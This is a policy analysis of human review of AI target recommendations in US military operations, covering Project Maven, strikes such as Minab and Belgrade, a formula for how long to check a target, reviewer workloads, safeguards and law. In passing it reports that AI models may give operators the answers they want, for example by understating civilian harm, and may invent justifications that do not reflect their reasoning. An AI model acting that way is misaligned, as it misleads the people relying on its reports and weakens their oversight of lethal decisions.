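The timing also suggests that the increase began before Maven. The United States carried out a record 31 strikes in 2017 and 45 in 2018 up to mid-December, according to official figures cited by The Soufan Center, a security research organisation. Maven arrived in December 2017, so it could not have contributed to most of that year's strikes.

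Comparing the two periods in the table does not separate the effect of Maven from the effect of the rule change. About 15 of the 24 months before Maven fell under the strict rules and nine under the loose ones, while the months after Maven fell under the new policy. The comparison is therefore largely between strict and loose rules. A better one would compare the nine months of 2017 that had loose rules but no Maven with the months that followed, but it would include few strikes, and the fighting itself may have changed.

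It is also unclear how much anyone used the software. Kraus writes that the special operators in Somalia found it useless at first and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes detect people and vehicles, and during one raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human observers had missed. More than half of its detections were still wrong. Any strikes made while Maven was disconnected fall in the table's "after" period, although the software could not have affected them.

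The number of civilian deaths in Somalia is disputed. In 2020 US Africa Command admitted only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of attacks there, while Airwars thought the number of deaths could be dozens of times higher, according to The Intercept (2020). Airwars counts alleged strikes and minimum deaths, so its totals depend on what it can document. But the official figure seems too low to be useful for checking whether strikes became more dangerous.

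The Intercept mentions the other factors and says that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. It also says there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair answer to claims that it did, but the missing records could hide a benefit as well as a harm.

People who worked on Maven believe that it could save lives. One told Manson's readers that it could have done so in the 2021 Kabul strike, which used no Maven software. In a post that Kraus quotes, this team member argued that the ten victims would have lived if the military had used AI on its drone feeds sooner. This is a guess about what would have happened, and it is no more conclusive than the count from Somalia.

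To test either view, researchers would need to know, for each strike, whether staff used Maven, what it showed them, which rules applied and how long the review took. The Pentagon could compile some of this from its own records. The public has these details for very few strikes, but Manson's book revealed some of them for one attack in Syria.

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Shabibi recounts that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that the men were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

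If Barakat was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal error was judging the people in it to be a threat. The detection gave the commander an extra decision to make in the middle of a raid. If the men had been fighters, the same detection might have saved American soldiers. The public record does not show how long the commander had to decide or what else he knew about the vehicle.

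## How much checking a decision deserves

CSET proposed in a 2025 report that the pace of decisions should fit the contextual risk and the quality of the process behind them. A headquarters applying this has to decide how long to check a particular target. Checking reduces the chance of a mistake but delays the attack and occupies people who could be looking at something else. A reviewer should therefore keep checking as long as another minute prevents more expected harm than the delay causes.

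### A rule for when to stop

Suppose a recommendation has a probability *p*₀ of being wrong before anyone checks it. Acting on a mistake does harm *L*, and each minute of delay costs *c*, in the same units. If there is an error, the reviewer finds it at a steady rate *k* per minute. After *t* minutes,

Chance of an uncaught error = *p*₀ × exp(−*kt*)

The next minute of checking prevents expected harm of about *k* × *p*₀ × exp(−*kt*) × *L*, which shrinks as the check goes on. The reviewer should stop when it has fallen to *c*, which gives

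Best checking time = (1/*k*) × ln(*p*₀*kL*/*c*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If *p*₀*kL*/*c* is below one, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the best checking time is zero.

The table uses invented numbers. In each row, 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong (*p*₀ = 0.05) and an error takes ten minutes to find on average (*k* = 0.1).

| Harm from a mistake (*L*) | Cost of delay per minute (*c*) | Best checking time | Chance of an uncaught error |
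|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 23 minutes | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 46 minutes | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 500 | None | 5% |

In the last row, which resembles the case of an incoming missile, the first minute of checking would prevent about 50 units of harm but cause 500. In the second row, the harm is ten times as large but only twice as much checking is justified, because every extra 23 minutes of checking removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors.

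Lijo (*Counting the Bandages*, 2026) traces the formula to the mathematician Bernard Koopman and the theory of search, which began when a US Navy research group needed to find submarines in the Second World War (*On the true detection probability*, 2023). Bartolucci and Vivo (*Queue & AI*, 2026) derive the same formula for people who review AI output. All of this work assumes a steady rate of detection. De Guenin (*Optimum Distribution of Effort*, 1961) called that assumption "fairly realistic in many military applications" but a poor fit in others, and Lijo finds that the logarithmic result no longer holds when detection follows other patterns.

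A reviewer who follows the formula leaves errors at a rate of *c*/(*kL*), which doesn't depend on *p*₀. If an improved system were wrong 2 per cent of the time instead of 5, the best checking time in the first row would fall from 23 minutes to 14, but 0.5 per cent of decisions would still be wrong. As Lijo puts it, a better model makes the work "faster, not cleaner". Accuracy improves only once the software's own error rate is below 0.5 per cent, at which point checking is no longer worthwhile.

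Even someone who reasons perfectly can make worse decisions with AI advice. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study a person who receives advice and then decides how much effort to put into gathering more information. When there are only two possibilities, such as target or not a target, advice never lowers the average quality of the final decision. With three or more it can, because advice may leave the person confident enough to skip a useful check. Skipping the check saves the person effort, but in targeting, other people would suffer the consequences of the worse decision.

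### Independent checks and longer checks

Spending more time on a check helps only if the check can detect the error. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade while trying to hit a Yugoslav military supply headquarters about 300 metres away. The CIA's director described to Congress in detail the reviews that missed the mistake (Tenet 1999, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*).

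An intelligence officer had the headquarters' street address but not its coordinates. He estimated them with a land-navigation technique that gives only an approximate position, and chose the wrong building. At three CIA meetings to review the target, nobody asked how he had located it. Military reviewers then compared the coordinates with a database entry that an analyst had made for the same target, a check Tenet called a "circular process". Every database still had the embassy at its old address four miles away, so the estimate showed no harm to protected sites nearby. Tenet thought the databases mattered more than the outdated map that many people blamed.

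The reviewers had about three weeks between the work on the coordinates and the strike, and Tenet refused to blame time pressure. American officials who had visited the embassy knew where it was, but nobody working on the target consulted them. Another intelligence officer, who had heard of the target by chance, remembered that the supply headquarters was a block from the chosen building. He called the task force in Naples three days before the strike and found supporting evidence that evening, but he left for a training course without passing it on. When he called again, the aircraft was on its way. Asking one person who knew where either building was would probably have helped more than another three weeks of the same review.

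Bartolucci and Vivo's model allows for this by including errors that review cannot remove. Suppose 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, including 3 per cent that are wrong because of stale database entries, and the reviewer's only source is that database. With the harm and delay values in the table's first row, the reviewer should stop after 14 minutes, when 3.5 per cent are still wrong. Ten more minutes with the same file would add 50 units of loss from delay and prevent about 32 units of harm. Spending those ten minutes comparing the entry with a recent image would add the same loss from delay but prevent 240 units of harm, if it caught four-fifths of the stale entries.

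A second source is useful only if its information has a different origin, unlike the repeated reports aboard the Vincennes that the aircraft was descending. If a new satellite image takes hours to arrive, the rule applies to those hours too.

According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, US Central Command added more open-source intelligence to its targeting process after the Minab strike, and Maven now flags inconsistencies in the data behind a target. Both changes could raise *k* by giving reviewers evidence from outside the official database. But Maven cannot correct that database, so unless a person does, reviewers will have to catch the same error each time the target comes up.

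### When there are too few reviewers

The rule so far ignores how many other targets are waiting, but reviewers with too many cases check each one less well. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output where mistakes are serious, cites evidence from patent offices. When examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

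Suppose a team has 600 minutes of review time in a shift and receives 40 targets like the one in the table's first row. Checking each for 23 minutes would take about 920 minutes. The headquarters could increase the number of reviewers by half, or review 26 targets and leave the other 14 for later. It could also cut every check to 15 minutes, which would raise the rate of uncaught errors from 0.5 to 1.1 per cent, or from one every five shifts to nearly one every two. If nobody chooses, the reviewers will probably end up shortening their checks.

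In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, this drift is rational. A minute spent on one case delays every case behind it, so each minute does more harm as the queue grows. The rule would give the 15-minute check if each minute counted as a loss of 11 units instead of 5. In one example, making risky cases more common lengthened the queue and raised the risk at which a reviewer would check a case from about 11 to 33 per cent. Reviewers therefore passed more doubtful cases unchecked just when there were more of them. Telling them to be careful would not change this, because they were already making the best use of their time.

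*Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) reaches a similar conclusion about services such as medical diagnosis. As the queue grows, the person doing the tests should settle for less certainty, and should sometimes give a diagnosis that the test results contradict. A long queue is a much weaker excuse for approving a doubtful target than for giving a doubtful diagnosis, because a clinic has to do something with every patient, while a targeting staff can leave a target alone.

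People are not very good at adjusting their checking to the length of a queue. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* reports a laboratory test in which participants stopped checking too early when few cases were waiting and too late when many were. As a result, their accuracy was lower and their delays were longer than necessary. For a targeting staff, stopping too early may be the more serious mistake, because quiet months are the easiest time to check old entries on a standing target list.

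A team that cannot add people can still use its time better by spending more of it on the targets where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose a mistake on one of the 40 targets would do 100,000 units of harm for ten of them and 10,000 for the other 30. An equal split gives each target 15 minutes. If the team spends about 32 minutes on each of the ten and 9 on each of the others, expected harm falls by 45 per cent. The number of uncaught errors would rise from about 0.45 to 0.62 a shift, because most targets get a shorter check. A commander who counted errors without weighing them by harm would therefore think the change had made things worse.

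Reviewers should also choose cases where their answer could change what happens. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) compares this method with others, such as picking the cases where the software is least certain. The method worked best when a reviewer's answer could realistically change the best action, and had no consistent advantage when it could not. For example, if software can't tell whether a building is a barracks or a depot, but the commander would leave both alone this week, reviewers don't need to check it urgently.

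### Four kinds of decision

The same rule leads to very different amounts of checking in missile defence, dynamic targeting, deliberate targeting and decisions that could widen a war.

| Decision | Cost of delay | Harm from a mistake | Checking that is worth doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Very high within seconds | Usually a wasted interceptor; sometimes an airliner or a friendly aircraft | Quick checks of instruments; most of the work beforehand |
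| Dynamic targeting | Depends on how soon the target may leave | Often civilian deaths | Minutes, or longer if someone can keep the target in view |
| Deliberate targeting | Usually low for a fixed site | Civilian deaths, sometimes many | A full review with an independent source, repeated shortly before the attack |
| Choices that could escalate a war | Varies, and leaders often set the deadline | Possibly enormous and irreversible | Evidence from several separate sources, including about the other side's intentions |

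Talbert accepts that some safeguards must relax in missile defence, where seconds determine who survives. But the zero in the first table depends on a check that takes ten minutes to find an error. If a look at the altitude read-out would find one in two seconds on average, the best checking time under the rule is about seven seconds, even when each minute of delay adds 500 units of harm. If the aircraft could be an airliner and the harm from an error is 1,000,000 units, the best time with the slow check is 23 minutes. No crew under attack has that long, so it has to rely on fast checks and on work done earlier, such as getting airline schedules and deciding when to switch on an automatic mode.

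In dynamic targeting, the main risk of delay is losing the target. Suppose destroying a missile launcher is worth 1,000 units and the launcher has a 3 per cent chance of driving away each minute. Each minute of waiting then loses roughly 30 units of expected value, and with harm of 10,000 units the best check lasts about five minutes. If a drone can follow the launcher, and this cuts the chance of losing it to 0.6 per cent a minute, the best check lasts 21 minutes. A commander can therefore sometimes gain time to think by assigning a drone. Waiting would lose more, perhaps much more, if the launcher were about to fire.

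Most deliberate targets can wait. For the Minab school, waiting would have meant leaving one building out of the first day's attacks. If that had done 0.5 units of harm a minute, staff following the rule would have spent 46 minutes checking, even if a mistake would have done only 10,000 units of harm. A check also goes out of date, because a family or a school can move in afterwards, so staff should split the time between an early review and a shorter one just before the attack.

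Decisions that could escalate a war deserve the most care, and Talbert wants the process for making them to stay slow. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, likewise recommends direct human control for "commitment-sensitive decisions", with people's role changing as tempo, uncertainty and the risk of escalation change. The two agree on this point even though Annett is more enthusiastic about speed, but neither tests the idea.

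A decision can belong to two of these kinds at once. Suppose the launcher belongs to a nuclear-armed state and a mistaken strike would do 1,000,000 units of harm. The best check then lasts about 51 minutes, and the launcher will probably be gone by then. If the commander fired after 20 minutes, the expected harm would still be about 6,800 units, against a gain of 1,000, so the commander should let the launcher go. The checking-time rule only determines when more checking stops being worthwhile, and the commander has to decide separately whether to attack.

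Even very high stakes don't justify checking forever. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that further information eventually adds too little to justify the wait. In its worked example, a decision-maker could ignore everything after the eighth observation. In a decision about escalation, a ninth look at the same radar track may be worth very little, but a call to the other government could still change the decision.

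### Objections to calculating the pace

Nobody knows these numbers. Errors in estimating harm and delay matter less than they might seem to, because the logarithm dampens them, and doubling *L* adds only seven minutes. Underestimating the software's error rate is worse than overestimating it, so a headquarters in doubt should assume its software is worse than advertised. In the table's first row, where the true error rate is 5 per cent, a reviewer who believes it is 0.5 per cent will skip the check and lose 335 units compared with the best choice, while one who believes it is 50 per cent will check for 46 minutes and lose only 70.

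Lijo tested the effect of false confidence on an AI reviewer of financial briefs, 30 per cent of which contained a wrong figure. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when told the true error rate, but when told the rate was 3 per cent, it made about seven fewer checks out of a possible nine, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified didn't help much. The test used one AI model following costs written into its instructions, so it doesn't show how officers would behave.

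A headquarters can measure *p*₀, but this takes many cases and independent evidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that software is wrong less than 0.5 per cent of the time, auditors would need about 600 similar cases in a row without an error. They would also need to check those cases against independent evidence, since an audit against the software's own stale database would pass every stale entry. Even good records of past strikes are not enough. Hamre (1999), then deputy defence secretary, told Congress that the Belgrade mistake was the only one of its kind he knew of in the campaign. One known error among many hundreds of targets is too little data for a reliable rate, and the count leaves out any undiscovered errors.

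Many people will also object to putting a price on lives. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) argues that without some common scale there is no principled way to decide when to stop, but the scale needn't be money. Only the ratio of *L* to *c* affects the checking time, so a commander can express the harm from a mistake as a length of delay. We can also use the rule to infer that length from when a commander stops checking. With the table's values for *p*₀ and *k*, a commander who stops after five minutes is acting as if a mistaken strike were no worse than five and a half hours of delay. Most commanders would reject that comparison if asked, and they could do so without putting a price on anyone's life.

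The calculation also cannot replace the legal duty to verify a target; it can only justify checking beyond what the law requires. Even if the result is zero minutes, attackers are still responsible for any check they could have made.

The hardest problem is that the person who estimates the loss from delay often wants the attack to go ahead. In the table's first row, overstating that loss tenfold, from 5 units a minute to 50, reduces the best checking time from 23 minutes to zero. A commander could do this in good faith by treating every building on the list as if it were as urgent as the whole campaign. The haste that CNN's sources described before the Minab strike may be an example, since postponing the attack on one building would not have delayed the whole campaign.

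## Rules, staffing and software that limit the pace

A commander who wants an attack to go ahead is in a poor position to judge how long it can be delayed. A headquarters can settle part of that question in advance by deciding when staff may use the software, how many cases one reviewer may take and which checks nobody can skip. Each of these limits slows the work or requires more staff, and published trials of them in a real targeting headquarters are hard to find.

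### Permission for particular conditions

CSET offers the Navy's Close-in Weapon System, a short-range gun, as a model. The gun has only seconds to hit an incoming missile, so the crew has no time to debate each shot. They can decide beforehand whether to switch on the automatic setting, when there is still time to ask which friendly ships and aircraft are nearby.

Probasco and colleagues want commanders to take account of the time, place and context when authorising AI decision support. They say commanders should be able to withdraw permission, and should do so if conditions change in ways that would affect the software. Commanders already issue special instructions of this kind for other systems.

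Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, reported by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Current versions may do better, but a commander could still let analysts rely on detections only in conditions where testers have measured their accuracy, and use the software in fog only to suggest where to look.

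Permission to use a tool can also depend on the user. Probasco and colleagues would not give a senior commander a language model meant to summarise reports for trained intelligence officers, because the commander may lack the background to notice errors or omissions in a summary.

Rules like these require test results for each setting. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to make vendors supply some of these results before the Pentagon awards a contract, in a standard document that lists a system's training data, known failures and suitable uses. Someone also has to notice when conditions change, which is easy with fog but not with an enemy's new camouflage or an outdated database entry.

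Strict conditions on automatic fire don't prevent every error. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack in the Gulf, the frigate USS Jarrett had its gun in an automatic mode. The gun fired at chaff, metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had launched to confuse the missile's radar, and four rounds hit the Missouri. Targeting software has a much wider range of uses than this gun, so a list of safe conditions for it would be longer and have more gaps.

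The Navy has decades of experience with the gun, but Probasco and colleagues cite no headquarters that has applied the same approach to decision support. They also warn that if software is easy to use, people may use it for everything, including tasks it should handle only in an emergency.

### Enough qualified people

Probasco and colleagues recommend that operators train both in a classroom and through practice, and that those involved in lethal decisions pass an exam for their role. A good exam would include errors only as often as they occur in real use. The West Point cadets resisted bad advice fairly well, but their adviser was wrong half the time, and a mistake is harder to catch after approving 95 correct recommendations in a row.

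Probasco and colleagues also want leaders to certify whole units, frequently or even continuously, because their conditions keep changing. Each unit would log how well its software performs and share the results with testing specialists. The certificate should lapse if the unit loses many of the people who earned it, because their replacements may not know its systems. When the USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker in 2017, some of the sailors controlling its steering were on loan from another ship and had not been adequately trained on the McCain's system.

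Certification requires exercise time and examiners, and small staffs have little time to spare. In a war, a commander may prefer to extend an expired certificate rather than send reviewers away for a week.

A headquarters also needs enough reviewers for the number of cases. Suppose each reviewer has six hours a shift for reviews and the commander requires 15 minutes per check. Each reviewer's cap is then 24 cases a shift, and ten reviewers can handle 240. If 300 cases arrive and there is no cap, the reviewers can cut each check to 12 minutes without telling anyone. With a cap, 60 cases are left over, and the commander has to find more reviewers, postpone some attacks or openly approve shorter checks.

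Staff can get around a cap on cases by putting more into each one. If a planner had filed all 13 buildings hit at Minab as one target, a 15-minute check would have allowed just over a minute per building. The cap should therefore count buildings or, better still, minutes of work. A cap on cases alone would also encourage reviewers to choose the easy ones.

The main drawback is that some reviewers will have little to do on quiet days except check old entries, so a manager may be tempted to cut their posts.

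*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls for people to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. If that meant 15 minutes at each of four stages, 1,000 targets would take 1,000 hours. A staff without that much time might give every target the same quick look, even though a building beside a market needs much more checking than a fuel depot in the desert.

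### Software that makes people stop

Talbert proposes three safeguards that slow people down before they make a judgement. The first is to have one person find the target and another approve the attack, as American dynamic targeting mostly does already. Where a small unit can't spare a second person, he would accept a short pause or a secondary check.

Having one person find a target and another approve it requires more staff and adds delay. It also achieves little if both people read the same file, as the reviewers of the Minab school apparently did. Having the same person pause before approving adds no evidence. The approver needs information that the finder did not use, such as a view from a different sensor.

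Talbert would also hide the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement, so that a figure like "97 per cent" does not determine that judgement. The closest test is an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, in which answering before seeing the AI's advice made people less likely to repeat its mistakes. But the experiment hid the advice itself, whereas Talbert's analysts would see the recommendation from the start, so it doesn't show that hiding only the score would help.

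Hiding the recommendation too would probably be a stronger safeguard, but analysts would then have to do the searching that the software is meant to do for them. A headquarters could do this for a random sample of cases. Hiding the score can also hide a useful warning that the software's confidence is low, although Talbert's separate demand that systems show competing explanations would help with this. Neither measure would stop a hurried analyst from clicking "agree" just to reveal the number.

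His third safeguard requires the decision-maker to write a sentence explaining why the target meets the criteria now, and the attack waits until they can. This takes little time, but an officer could have written, clearly but wrongly, that the building in Minab was part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Requiring the date and source of the newest evidence would be better. "Military compound, last confirmed in 2013" would at least have prompted a question.

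Talbert reports no trial of these safeguards. He accepts that some may be impractical in units with few people, or harmful in defensive operations that last only seconds.

A minimum decision time is simpler to enforce. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for urgent defences. Five seconds may be enough to stop a weapon that has clearly picked the wrong object, but it is far too short to check what a building is used for. Someone who waited five seconds before each approval could still approve 720 targets an hour. ARI designed the rule for autonomous weapons, and if it were applied to decision support, a 20-second review could seem long by comparison.

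### Maven as a second checker

The military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the Minab strike, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The command also tightened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before an attack.

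A flag is an independent check only if it uses information from outside the official database. Comparing the Minab entry with public maps could have revealed the school, but a search for contradictions within the old record might have found none. Because Maven now helps propose and check targets, a fault in its image analysis could affect both steps. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that AI models may produce the answers operators want, for example by understating the expected harm to civilians.

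Before the strike, some staff reportedly expected Maven to detect old data, which it could not do. It now can, so they have more reason to rely on it. Whether this reliance is dangerous depends on how many errors the software detects.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 planned targets are really civilian sites, and reviewers working alone would find half of them. Ten would remain on the list. If the reviewers also have a software checker and remove every civilian site that it flags, the number remaining depends on what they do with targets that have no flag:

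| | Reviewers still check targets without a flag | Reviewers stop checking them |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags 80% of the civilian sites | 2 remain | 4 remain |
| Software flags 40% of them | 6 remain | 12 remain |

Relying on the software alone is worse than having no software only if it finds fewer errors than the reviewers would have found without it. Even when the software is good, more errors are caught if people keep checking too. The left-hand column assumes that people and software miss different sites, so the benefit of using both would be smaller if they tended to miss the same ones.

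The Yeshiva World reports that some defence officials and outside experts still worry that wrong or outdated intelligence could lead to deadly mistakes. It gives no detection rate for Maven's new functions.

Flags should also be harder to bypass, since senior officials reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike. The software could hold back a flagged target until a named officer overrides the flag and records a reason. This would sometimes delay a valid attack. An enemy might also add a fake school to a public map next to an arms depot to trigger a flag, so staff would have to investigate each flag rather than simply obey it.

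### Measuring the quality of checks

A headquarters that displays targets per hour also needs figures on how well its staff check them.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations that reviewers reject | Whether reviewers ever disagree with the software | Careful and careless reviewers can have the same rate |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | How well people check | Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases |
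| Age of the newest independent evidence | Which targets need another look | An average can hide a few very old entries |
| Minutes per review | Whether checks get shorter as the queue grows | A reviewer can spend a long time on one bad source |
| Reports of near misses and incidents | Where the process nearly failed or did fail | More reports may only mean that people are more honest |

The rejection rate, often called the override rate, is easy to record but hard to interpret. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that they reject by mistake, then

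Rejection rate = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

The share of recommendations that reviewers reject may not show how well they catch errors. If 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the errors and wrongly reject 1 per cent of the correct recommendations will reject about 5 per cent overall, as will reviewers who catch only 20 per cent of the errors and wrongly reject 4.2 per cent of the correct recommendations. A very low rejection rate is more informative, because reviewers who reject only 1 per cent of these recommendations can catch at most a fifth of the errors.

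Supervisors can measure *d* directly by planting recommendations they know are wrong and counting how many the reviewers stop. If reviewers stop 80 out of 100, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. Supervisors should do this in exercises, because a false target in a live system could lead to a real attack.

After Minab, the age of the data may be the most urgent thing to measure. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former DIA analyst interviewed in a Sky documentary. The analyst said that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but that some records had gone years without review. Iran had hundreds of thousands of potential targets, and analysts had fully developed only a small fraction of them. According to the analyst, leaders knew about the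 backlog and considered the level of maintenance acceptable.

Revalidating 200,000 targets every five years would mean checking 40,000 a year. At two hours each, this would take about 47 analysts working 1,700 hours a year. Software that compares entries with recent images could reduce the work or help analysts choose which entries to check first.

An entry's age should be measured from the last independent evidence for it, not from its last approval. Reviewers had revalidated the Minab building repeatedly, so its approval date would have made the entry look up to date. The age of the oldest entries also matters more than the average age, which can hide them. If 990 entries are a month old and ten are ten years old, the average is only about two months.

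Probasco and colleagues propose that each unit appoint a responsible AI officer, modelled on the safety officers many units already have. These officers would report AI failures and user mistakes to a central collection that operators and researchers could search. When the proposal came out in April 2025, the Pentagon was still developing its own incident reporting process.

Probasco and colleagues propose publishing some of the reports so that other militaries can avoid the same mistakes. They add that a habit of reporting might help a government explain an AI failure that another country could mistake for an attack. But publishing too much could show an enemy how to fool the software. Reports may also be incomplete if the officer who files them works for the commander who made the mistake.

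### Law and Pentagon policy

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are not civilian. The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol. However, the duty is also considered customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty, according to *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), by the legal researcher Natali Gbele in Völkerrechtsblog. Woodcock and Dorsey also point to the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which calls for feasible precautions.

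The duty sets no minimum time. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so what is feasible depends on the information, time and equipment available. Gbele cites a report to the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal on NATO's 1999 bombing, according to which commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence. She argues that commanders who use AI must also check that the system is reliable, and that having a person approve its output is not enough.

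Woodcock and Dorsey worry that fast operations could change what counts as feasible. If every headquarters allows two minutes for a check, a two-minute check may come to seem reasonable. But better software could also raise the standard. Once staff can compare a target with public maps in seconds, a commander will find it harder to argue that the comparison was not feasible.

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers fully and partly autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets to people, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways. They attribute this gap to a mistaken assumption that human judgement is safe as long as a person makes the final decision. Defense One (2026) reports that Pentagon policy requires people to select every target, but argues that Maven lets the process move faster than people can validate its steps.

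Rosen and Anderson-Samways want an updated directive to make a specific person accountable for each attack that uses AI to generate targets or recommend lethal force. That would give the person a reason to slow down, but if they lacked the power or the time to refuse, the rule would mainly determine whom to blame afterwards.

They also propose conducting legal reviews of the software and recording the model's reasoning. The records would help investigators but could also mislead them. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that language models sometimes invent justifications that match what the user expects and do not reflect how the model reached its answer.

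In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Hudson (2026) objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. A pause on all attacks would be hard to accept during a war, and an enemy might stage incidents to trigger one. A narrower rule could suspend attacks only on targets that might share the same fault. After Minab, for example, it could have suspended attacks on any building near homes that was listed as a target based on old DIA data.

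Congress has so far legislated mainly on assessment. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways. In mid-2026 a Senate panel went further and approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged Congress to include "robust guardrails" on military AI in the 2027 act.

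The House text of that act, dated 8 December 2026, has sections on a test and evaluation repository and on a trial of automated data security for AI systems (U.S. House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). Better testing would help commanders decide when to authorise a tool, but it would not give reviewers more time.

International commitments are looser. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which dozens of states endorsed. It calls for training that reduces automation bias and for the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI. Neither document is legally binding, and neither sets a review time or a minimum number of staff.

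### Enemies who will not wait

These limits could give an enemy time to attack while staff complete the required paperwork. This is a real danger in urgent defence, for which Talbert and ARI both make exceptions, but an attack on a fixed building can usually wait.

Speed also helps less against an enemy who hides well. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds "less than half of the targets, not more", because the targets are camouflaged. Talbert describes public accounts of Chinese exercises in which decoys drew the attackers' strikes while real threats moved freely, and the attackers lost roughly half their force, though the details are limited. Attacking decoys faster mostly uses up ammunition sooner.

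Rules written in peacetime can be too slow for an emergency. A headquarters that requires a second approver may be unable to act if jamming cuts that person off. Commanders could decide in advance which checks to drop first in a surge, who can authorise this and when to restore the normal rules. They would then be less likely to drop whichever check is delaying them at the time.

Some officers already use a rule of thumb that Probasco and colleagues attribute to General Colin Powell. Under this rule, a commander should have at least 40 per cent of the relevant information before deciding, but should not wait for more than 70 per cent. The upper limit is a useful reminder that waiting for certainty can mean acting too late. But nobody can measure the percentage, and the rule sets the same limits whether a mistake would waste a shell or destroy a school.

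### Checks that become ritual

Talbert concedes that people under pressure will find ways around his safeguards, and that "ritualized compliance" could damage the judgement the safeguards are meant to protect. The repeated revalidation of the Minab school may be an example of such compliance. Each review left a record that someone had checked the building, which could have made the next reviewer less likely to check it.

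Adding another signature would probably make this worse. A headquarters would do better to keep a few checks that bring in new evidence, test them with planted errors, and drop those that never catch anything. It should be careful about dropping checks for rare errors, though. If one target in 500 is a civilian site, even a perfect check has about a 67 per cent chance of finding none in 200 cases.

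Reviewers also notice what their leaders want. In March 2026 Hegseth promised that the Iran operation would have "no stupid rules of engagement". In a memo on 26 May, Admiral Cooper told his forces to exercise judgement in every target nomination and wrote that the law of armed conflict "is not a constraint on our lethality", according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). A spokesman called the memo a general reminder.

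The memo is helpful, but it doesn't cover what will happen after a delayed strike. If a reviewer delays a strike because of a reasonable doubt, the target turns out to be valid, and a commander criticises the delay, everyone else on the shift will learn to approve targets.
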